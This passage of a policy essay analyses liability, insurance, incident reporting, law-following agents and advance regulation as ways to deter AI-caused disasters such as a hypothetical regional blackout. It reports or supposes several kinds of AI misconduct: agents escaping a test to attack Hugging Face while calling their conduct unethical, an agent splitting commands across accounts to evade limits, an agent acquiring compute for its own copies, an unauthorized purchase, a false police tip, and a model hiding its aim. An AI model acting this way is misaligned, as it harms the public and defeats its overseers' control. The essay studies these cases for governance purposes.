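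These observations date from 2018 or earlier, and Sandberg's remark suggests why AI agents might change the situation. When a weapon needs a large team, any member can go to the police or refuse to take part. An agent can do some of the team's work, and it may refuse less often than people do, as the machines did in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments. But nobody has used an agent to kill 400 people, so Hanson's demand for data is still fair.

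He also warns against basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases, and complains that Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of more powerful government. This is a good objection to mass surveillance but a much weaker one to closing responsibility gaps, which would be worth doing for accidents on the scale of the blackout even if no black ball exists.

Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as limited as they are now. He sees a range of positions between the two hypotheses and does not claim to know which is right, but he warns against relying on intuition to decide. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer in the Second World War, said that the atomic bomb would never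 go off, even though he had taught physics and chemistry.

Nielsen also finds Bostrom's definition awkward for beings very different from humans, since it is unclear what "governance" or "diverse motivations" would mean for them. It could be awkward for AI agents too, because its third feature describes a recognizably human range of motives. The agent in variant D, which sought computing power for its own copies, doesn't obviously fit. A world full of such agents might be vulnerable even if every human in it were peaceful.

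The apocalyptic residual may change in size. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that people become part of it through their experiences, and that totalitarian rule is an important cause. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The general point is plausible, though a novel is weak evidence about real terrorists. If he is right, governments could shrink the residual by treating people better and enlarge it with oppressive surveillance. Bostrom would answer that shrinking it helps little if even one remaining person can cause the catastrophe.

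### Reputation and conscience

Most people would not black out a region even if they were sure of getting away with it. Becker's model includes a person's willingness to break the law separately from the threat of punishment, and education might change that willingness. A responsibility gap would therefore not remove all restraint. The figure of one in 100,000 people who would act if they expected impunity is invented, and could be too high or too low.

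Conscience works without a court or an investigator, but the same experiments suggest that delegating to an AI agent may weaken it. Conscience also does little to prevent ordinary carelessness, because people don't feel guilty in advance about a risk they haven't noticed.

Damage to reputation is a more direct substitute for legal penalties. Nagin notes that the informal consequences of an arrest, such as the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of a job, may far exceed the sentence. They also fall on people whom the law has to let go. If the public knew whose agent had caused the blackout, the developer would lose customers and staff even if it had taken reasonable care and owed no damages. The families of the dead might find that more satisfying than a legal finding that no one was at fault.

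But reputation suffers only if people know whom to blame, so like the law, it doesn't deter when investigators can't identify the culprit. The threat to reputation also matters less to a developer that the disaster would bankrupt, because once the victims have taken the whole $5 billion, the company has no business left to lose. Its executives' own reputations would still suffer, which may be one of the better reasons to expect care from companies that could never pay for a disaster. Reputation is probably a strong incentive to prevent smaller accidents, which the company would survive.

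### Penalties after ruin

A penalty can be imposed only if someone is left to impose it. After an event that killed 15% of humanity, courts might not be working, and the person responsible might be dead. The threat of punishment also adds little to what someone who risks such an event already has to fear from the event itself.

Even if the courts survived, everyone would be judgment-proof. The largest company in the world could not compensate the families of 1.2 billion people, and a murderer can serve at most one lifetime in prison, whether he killed 400 people or a billion. In Shavell's terms, the harm grows as technology becomes more destructive, but the most that anyone can lose stays the same. The incentive to take care therefore reflects a shrinking share of the harm.

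Developers also lack the experience to judge how likely punishment is. People learn this partly by watching what happens to others, as when a driver slows down after seeing police stop speeding cars. Nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that happens once. The nearest substitute is seeing how societies treat smaller disasters and near misses. If no one has to pay or appear in court after the first few blackouts caused by AI agents, developers will reasonably expect the same after larger ones.

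Penalties after the event are thus most useful against disasters that society can survive and trace to someone, which could include the blackout. For anything much worse, the law would have to penalize people for taking the risk, before anyone knows whether disaster will follow.

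## Proposals for restoring deterrence

The threat of a penalty can fail in four ways after a disaster like the blackout. Investigators may not find the culprit. Victims may know who it was but be unable to prove fault. The culprit may not have enough money to pay the damages. Or a lawsuit may be impossible because the company has closed, the agent had no owner or the courts did not survive. Strict liability addresses only the second failure, by removing the need to prove fault, and most proposals are similarly narrow.

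| Proposal | No culprit found | No fault provable | No money to pay | No one left to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for lesser incidents | No help | Helps only alongside strict liability | Collects early, while the company can pay | Collects early, if lesser incidents happen first |
| Compulsory insurance and pools | Compensates victims if a pool also pays for untraced agents | No help by itself | Helps up to the limit of the cover | Helps if the company has closed, but not if society has collapsed |
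| Identifiers, records and reports | Helps, mainly with careless people | Helps | No help | No help |

Two other proposals are to build agents that refuse to commit crimes and to give governments powers over training. Both take effect before any harm occurs, so they can work even where all four failures would follow a disaster.

### Punitive damages for lesser incidents

American courts sometimes order a defendant to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, one reason is that compensation alone would deter too little. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using these damages for uninsurable risks, meaning possible harms so large that no court could enforce a compensation award. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system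 that kills a million people. The award would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance.

A court can still collect damages for smaller accidents. If such an accident comes from a weakness that could also cause a catastrophe, Weil would have the court add an amount for the catastrophe that has not happened. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for companies to expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause.

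In the blackout case, the developer has $5 billion and the losses are $20 billion, so $15 billion cannot be collected from it. At a 1% chance a year, the developer imposes an expected $150 million a year on other people without paying for it. Suppose its agents also cause two lesser incidents a year, such as a town losing power for an hour after an agent evades its limit. Adding $75 million to the damages for each would make up the $150 million. Together with the $50 million a year the developer already expects to lose from the blackout, this would equal the blackout's full expected loss of $200 million a year.

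This can give the developer good reason to install the $40 million monitoring system that halves the chance of a blackout. Under ordinary strict liability, the system saves the developer only $25 million a year. If it also prevents one of the two lesser incidents, it saves another $75 million.

An American court might not allow the $75 million. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages awarded on top of $1 million in compensation, and said few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. At nine times the compensation, the town's outage would have to cause at least $8.3 million in damage to support the full amount. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case, and the people who might die in a future blackout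 are not parties. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is more helpful to Weil. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had worked.

Most states also reserve punitive damages for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct. A developer that took reasonable care would owe none, but Weil's proposal is meant to cover the risk that remains after reasonable care. A legislature could change the standard or charge the $75 million as a fine, but the Constitution forbids excessive fines too.

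The practical objections may be more serious. A jury hearing a case about one town's outage would have to estimate the chance that the same weakness blacks out a region. No one has the data to tell whether that chance is 0.1% a year or 5%, and the right addition to damages would be $7.5 million in the first case and $375 million in the second.

Some incidents also reveal serious failures but do too little damage for most people to sue. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, despite OpenAI's safeguards against unauthorized purchases. Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that the same failure might have allowed much larger losses.

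A company could also learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. Suppose the developer spends $10 million on software that stops one outage a year but does not change the chance of a regional blackout. If courts keep charging $75 million per incident, the developer saves a net $65 million. Courts should then charge $150 million for the one remaining incident, but they would have to know that the blackout risk had not changed. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might eliminate such warning shots without doing much about catastrophic risk. He proposes that the formula give heavy weight to how closely the two risks move together, so the largest additions to damages would apply to harms whose prevention also makes the catastrophe less likely.

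Nothing can restore deterrence when no smaller incident precedes the mass harm. An agent that hides its own aim until it can act on it may cause no small accidents beforehand. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that uninsurable risks of this kind are hard to address through liability.

### Compulsory insurance and industry pools

Punitive damages would go to the people in the town that lost power for an hour, but the victims of a regional blackout could still collect only what the companies had left. The rest of the money has to come from another source. Many countries make drivers buy insurance because few drivers could pay the damages for a death. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar requirement for some uses of AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarizes a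 talk in which Weil proposed that the required coverage increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

Compulsory insurance improves deterrence only if insurers can inspect what they insure. An insurer covering the developer for the full $20 billion would need to charge about $200 million a year, before its own costs and profit. If it charged $100 million to a developer with the monitoring system, the developer would spend $40 million on the system and save $100 million in premiums. But if the insurer could not tell careful developers from careless ones, it would have to charge them all the same, and the system would not reduce the developer's premium. An insured developer would then have less reason to take care than an uninsured one with $5 billion to lose.

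Many insurers have been trying to avoid this risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude harm from AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Some specialists do offer cover. Armilla began selling cover for AI errors through underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has advertised cover for agents that pass its tests, with a limit of $50 million, which is 1/400 of the cost of the blackout.

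AI accidents may be difficult to insure because many could happen at once. Car insurers rely on drivers not all crashing on the same day. Weil and colleagues point out that many products may fail together if they run on the same model, and that an AI system controlling critical infrastructure could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The American nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover the worst accident that a reactor might cause. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Congress has since amended it, compensation comes in layers:

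1. Each large nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors.
3. Together these layers provide about $16 billion. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress has to decide what else to do for the victims.

The insurance also covers suppliers, so victims do not have to work out whether the operator or a parts maker was at fault. For a serious enough accident, the law can bar operators from using most of their usual defenses. The system is largely untested. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, and no accident has reached the second layer.

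An AI pool could work the same way. Suppose 50 other developers each had to pay up to $300 million after a blackout. Their $15 billion and the culprit's $5 billion would cover the whole loss. But this would add almost nothing to the culprit's own incentive, because the monitoring system would still save it only $25 million.

But the pool would give developers a strong interest in one another's safety. If each of the other 50 has a 1% chance of causing a blackout, a member expects to pay $150 million a year for their accidents. If all of them installed the monitoring system, that cost would fall by $75 million. Each member would also save $25 million from installing the system itself, so a rule requiring every member to install the $40 million system would leave them all better off. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and its findings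 affect their insurance premiums.

Reactor operators cannot avoid their pool, because a reactor needs a license and cannot move, but an AI developer can avoid one by releasing its model from a country that doesn't require it. The cap also leaves victims to bear any losses above it. If AI companies had only a $16 billion pool like the nuclear industry's, it would fall $4 billion short of covering the blackout.

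A pool, unlike insurance, can pay victims when the culprit is unknown, but neither helps catch the culprit. British motor insurers jointly fund a bureau that compensates people hit by drivers the police never trace. Haykel calls schemes that pay without assigning fault a "net", in contrast to the "stick" of liability. Such a scheme would leave the families of the 400 dead much better off, but it would not deter the person who caused the blackout from causing another unless investigators could identify that person.

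### Agent identifiers and activity records

Shavit and colleagues' 2023 white paper for OpenAI suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that can be traced to the user responsible for it. A grid operator could then refuse commands from any agent without an identifier. An identifier shows whose agent acted, but a court also needs to know what the agent did and what people told it to do. The deployer would therefore have to keep a record of the agent's instructions, the tools it used, any warnings it produced and the approvals it received.

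Such records are useful evidence only if nobody has altered them. One safeguard is to compute a short digital fingerprint of each day's record and deposit it with an outside body. Changing even one line later would produce a fingerprint that doesn't match the deposited one. The outside body never has to see the record's contents.

Better identification alone would not be enough. The man whom criminals offered $1 million to black out a region had a 30% chance of being identified, a 50% chance of being within a court's reach and a 50% chance of having his state of mind proved, so his chance of conviction was 7.5%. Doubling the chance of identification would raise his chance of conviction to 15%, but he would still accept because the expected penalty would be $750,000, less than the $1 million offered. If nothing else changed, the chance of identification would have to reach 80% to deter him.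 If the records also raised the chance of proving his state of mind to 80%, the chance of identification would have to reach only 50%.

The records would contain much private information, since people give agents access to their email, medical appointments and bank accounts. A government could use them to watch its critics, and thieves could steal them. Shavit and colleagues would keep identifiers optional in many situations but let other parties demand one for high-stakes activities such as financial transactions. An identifier could also work like a license plate, with a number that anyone can read, while the registry releases the name behind it only with a court's permission. Requiring an identifier seems reasonable for an agent that controls a region's electricity, where few users have a good reason to be anonymous, but it would be excessive for one that answers questions about a medical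 condition.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem. In variant C, the user could delete the identifier and keep no records, since he runs the altered copy on his own machine. Requiring identification at the point of access would help, because the grid operator could reject any agent without an identifier, whatever model it ran on. But he could steal someone else's identifier, as the members of Storm-2139 stole customers' credentials. Investigators would then trace the agent to an innocent person, who might find it hard to prove that it was not theirs.

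Identifiers would also have helped little after the attack on Hugging Face, because agents that escape from a test are unlikely to carry valid ones. Requiring developers to search their own records when a victim publishes details of an attack might have revealed OpenAI's part sooner. These measures work best on companies and users who were careless but are not trying to hide, as in variants B and D.

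### Incident reports and preserved evidence

On October 9, 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that AI companies report incidents immediately and repair the harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force called reporting "not optional" but did not explain how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

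A week later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that defines what companies should report. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is harmed. The agent in variant B would have caused a control incident as soon as it split its commands among several accounts, weeks before any blackout. Variant A would not qualify, because the user ordered the attack. The guidance also covers near-misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

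Such records could supply some of the data that Weil's formula lacks. If companies reported a thousand evasions of limits and three led to serious outages, a court would have some basis for estimating the risk from the next evasion. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that reports could show insurers which controls reduce risk and help courts tell foreseeable failures from new ones.

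Companies can report only the incidents they notice. One of Anthropic's models sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Hoefer reports that the company detected it only in late September. Reporting rules also leave out much of what an investigator needs. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds that these laws do not specify what evidence a company must keep. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

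The AI Kill Switch Act would fill part of this gap. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A summary in Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) gives its main terms:

- It generally covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.
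- These companies must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security may order them to do so.
- They must report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights and data on its activity.
- Penalties can reach $2 million a day for violations, and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order.

Investigators could use the saved weights to run the same model on a simulated grid and see how often it evades limits. Without the weights, the victims in variant B might never be able to prove that the model was defective if the developer had already replaced it.

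The department's emergency powers apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. These powers would not help much against the altered copy in variant C. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu still hoped to pass the bill before the current Congress ends.

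Companies will compare the penalty for hiding an incident with the cost of reporting it. Suppose reporting an incident costs $75 million in punitive damages, and a hidden incident has a 30% chance of being discovered. Hiding it is then cheaper on average unless discovery adds a penalty of more than $175 million on top of the damages. At $2 million a day, the bill's penalty would take 88 days to reach that level.

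The administration has tried leniency instead. In mid-November, the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The limit applies to agency penalties, so victims could presumably still sue. American aviation keeps similar leniency narrow. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation was a crime or led to an accident. A similar rule for AI would encourage the deployer in variant B to report the split commands before the blackout, but would not excuse it for the deaths if it did nothing about those commands.

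### Agents that refuse to commit crimes

All these measures rely on making someone fear the consequences. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes relying less on that fear. It argues that in high-stakes settings, developers should design agents to obey core parts of the law, such as criminal and constitutional law, and to refuse illegal orders. The paper warns against AI henchmen, agents that are loyal to their users and break the law whenever doing so serves those users. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read laws in ordinary language, so developers could train them to follow a much wider range. Their proposal would give agents legal duties, but not necessarily rights.

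Refusal can stop people whom no penalty would deter. In the earlier example, 10 people would try to cause a blackout regardless of the law, and another 100 would try only if they expected no punishment. Each attempt would have a 5% chance of killing 400 people.

| | People who carry out an attack | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No fear of punishment, and agents always obey | 110 | 2,200 |
| Punishment deters the 100, but agents always obey | 10 | 200 |
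| No fear of punishment, but agents refuse 90% of attackers | 11 | 220 |
| Punishment deters the 100, and agents refuse 90% of the rest | 1 | 20 |

The 90% figure is invented and assumes that a refused attacker gives up. If each rewording of a request had an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tried 22 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Deployers therefore need to back up refusals by suspending accounts after repeated attempts. Reliable refusal would restore the check that human staff provided, and machines mostly did not, in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments.

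An agent can also help with a crime without breaking the law at any step it can see. Krook's example of an attack divided into legal jobs would work on agents as well as people if a user gave each job to a different agent. Lawful conduct can also be deadly. In variant B, no criminal statute specifically forbids switching on a region's freezers in the same minute, so an agent that followed only criminal law might have done it anyway. To refuse, it would have had to recognize that the risk was reckless, which is much harder than recognizing theft.

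An agent may also know the law and still break it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face described their conduct as unethical and carried on, so better legal knowledge would not have stopped them. In variant D, the developer had already failed to train the model to want only what people asked of it, and there is little reason to expect that training it to obey the law would work better. In variant C, the releaser would remove the trained respect for the law along with the other safeguards.

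It is also unclear whose laws the agent should follow. An agent that refuses every illegal request would refuse to help a journalist publish criticism of the government in a country that bans it. Limiting the duty to serious crimes such as killing and sabotage avoids most of these cases and still covers variant A. Somebody would also have to check that agents refuse, preferably before they control critical systems such as a power grid, which again raises the question of what governments should require in advance.

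### Liability or control in advance

According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Like David Sacks, Bessent prefers liability to new rules. The strongest reason for this view is that developers know their models better than officials do. A regulator's list of required precautions will soon be out of date, whereas a developer that pays for the harm has a reason to keep looking for better ones.

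Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants more control in advance. His November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a small competitor. The law could address it by exempting small developers and keeping the companies out of the regulator's decisions, which would leave most of the plan intact.

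Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares the two approaches. Liability works better when companies know more about the risk than regulators do, and it is usually cheaper to run because courts act only after harm has occurred. Regulation works better when those who cause harm could not pay for it or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both of these conditions hold in the blackout case. The main argument for liability there is that the developer knows more than regulators do, but outside testing would reduce that advantage by giving officials the same information.

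Legal scholars divide along similar lines. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that companies impose risks on people who do not benefit from them. But he also acknowledges that liability handles competition badly. One company's advance may push its rivals to hurry and take less care, and he thinks courts could not sensibly hold the first company liable for the resulting harm.

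Prior control misses some dangerous models and blocks some safe ones. Suppose a government tests 100 new models, one of which would cause a $20 billion disaster, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. On average it prevents $16 billion in harm and blocks about five safe models. If each wrongful block costs society $1 billion, the test is well worth its $5 billion cost. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the same test would block about 50 safe models, at a cost of $50 billion, for each $16 billion in harm it prevented, and would do more harm than good. For an agent that could at worst take someone's place in a fitness class, a lawsuit or a refund is the better remedy.

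Amodei's approach, a rule against training or releasing a model that has not passed certain tests, is more suitable than liability for disasters that could kill a large part of humanity, even if the tests are imperfect and wrongly delay some safe models. Damages cannot bring back the 400 people who died in the blackout, but the fear of having to pay them can help prevent such deaths. Liability cannot do this for a catastrophe that would leave no court to award damages, unless lesser incidents come first and the damages for those are high enough. Officials can penalize a company for breaking a testing rule before any catastrophe happens.

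American policy in December 2026 provided only part of either approach. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the White House announced its accord with the industry. On December 3, the task force and the companies set an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the Justice Department promised the same day to prosecute misconduct involving AI but declined to act as a "general regulator". Prosecutors would still need a guilty person, and victims would still face the unsettled law that Bessent and Sacks rely on.

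Advance rules can cover infrastructure as well as the training of models. For example, a regulator could forbid grid operators to accept commands affecting more than a tenth of a region's load unless separate equipment enforces a cap. This rule would cost little and would work in all four variants. It would not protect hospitals, water systems or laboratories, each of which would need its own rule, written by people who know how it can fail.
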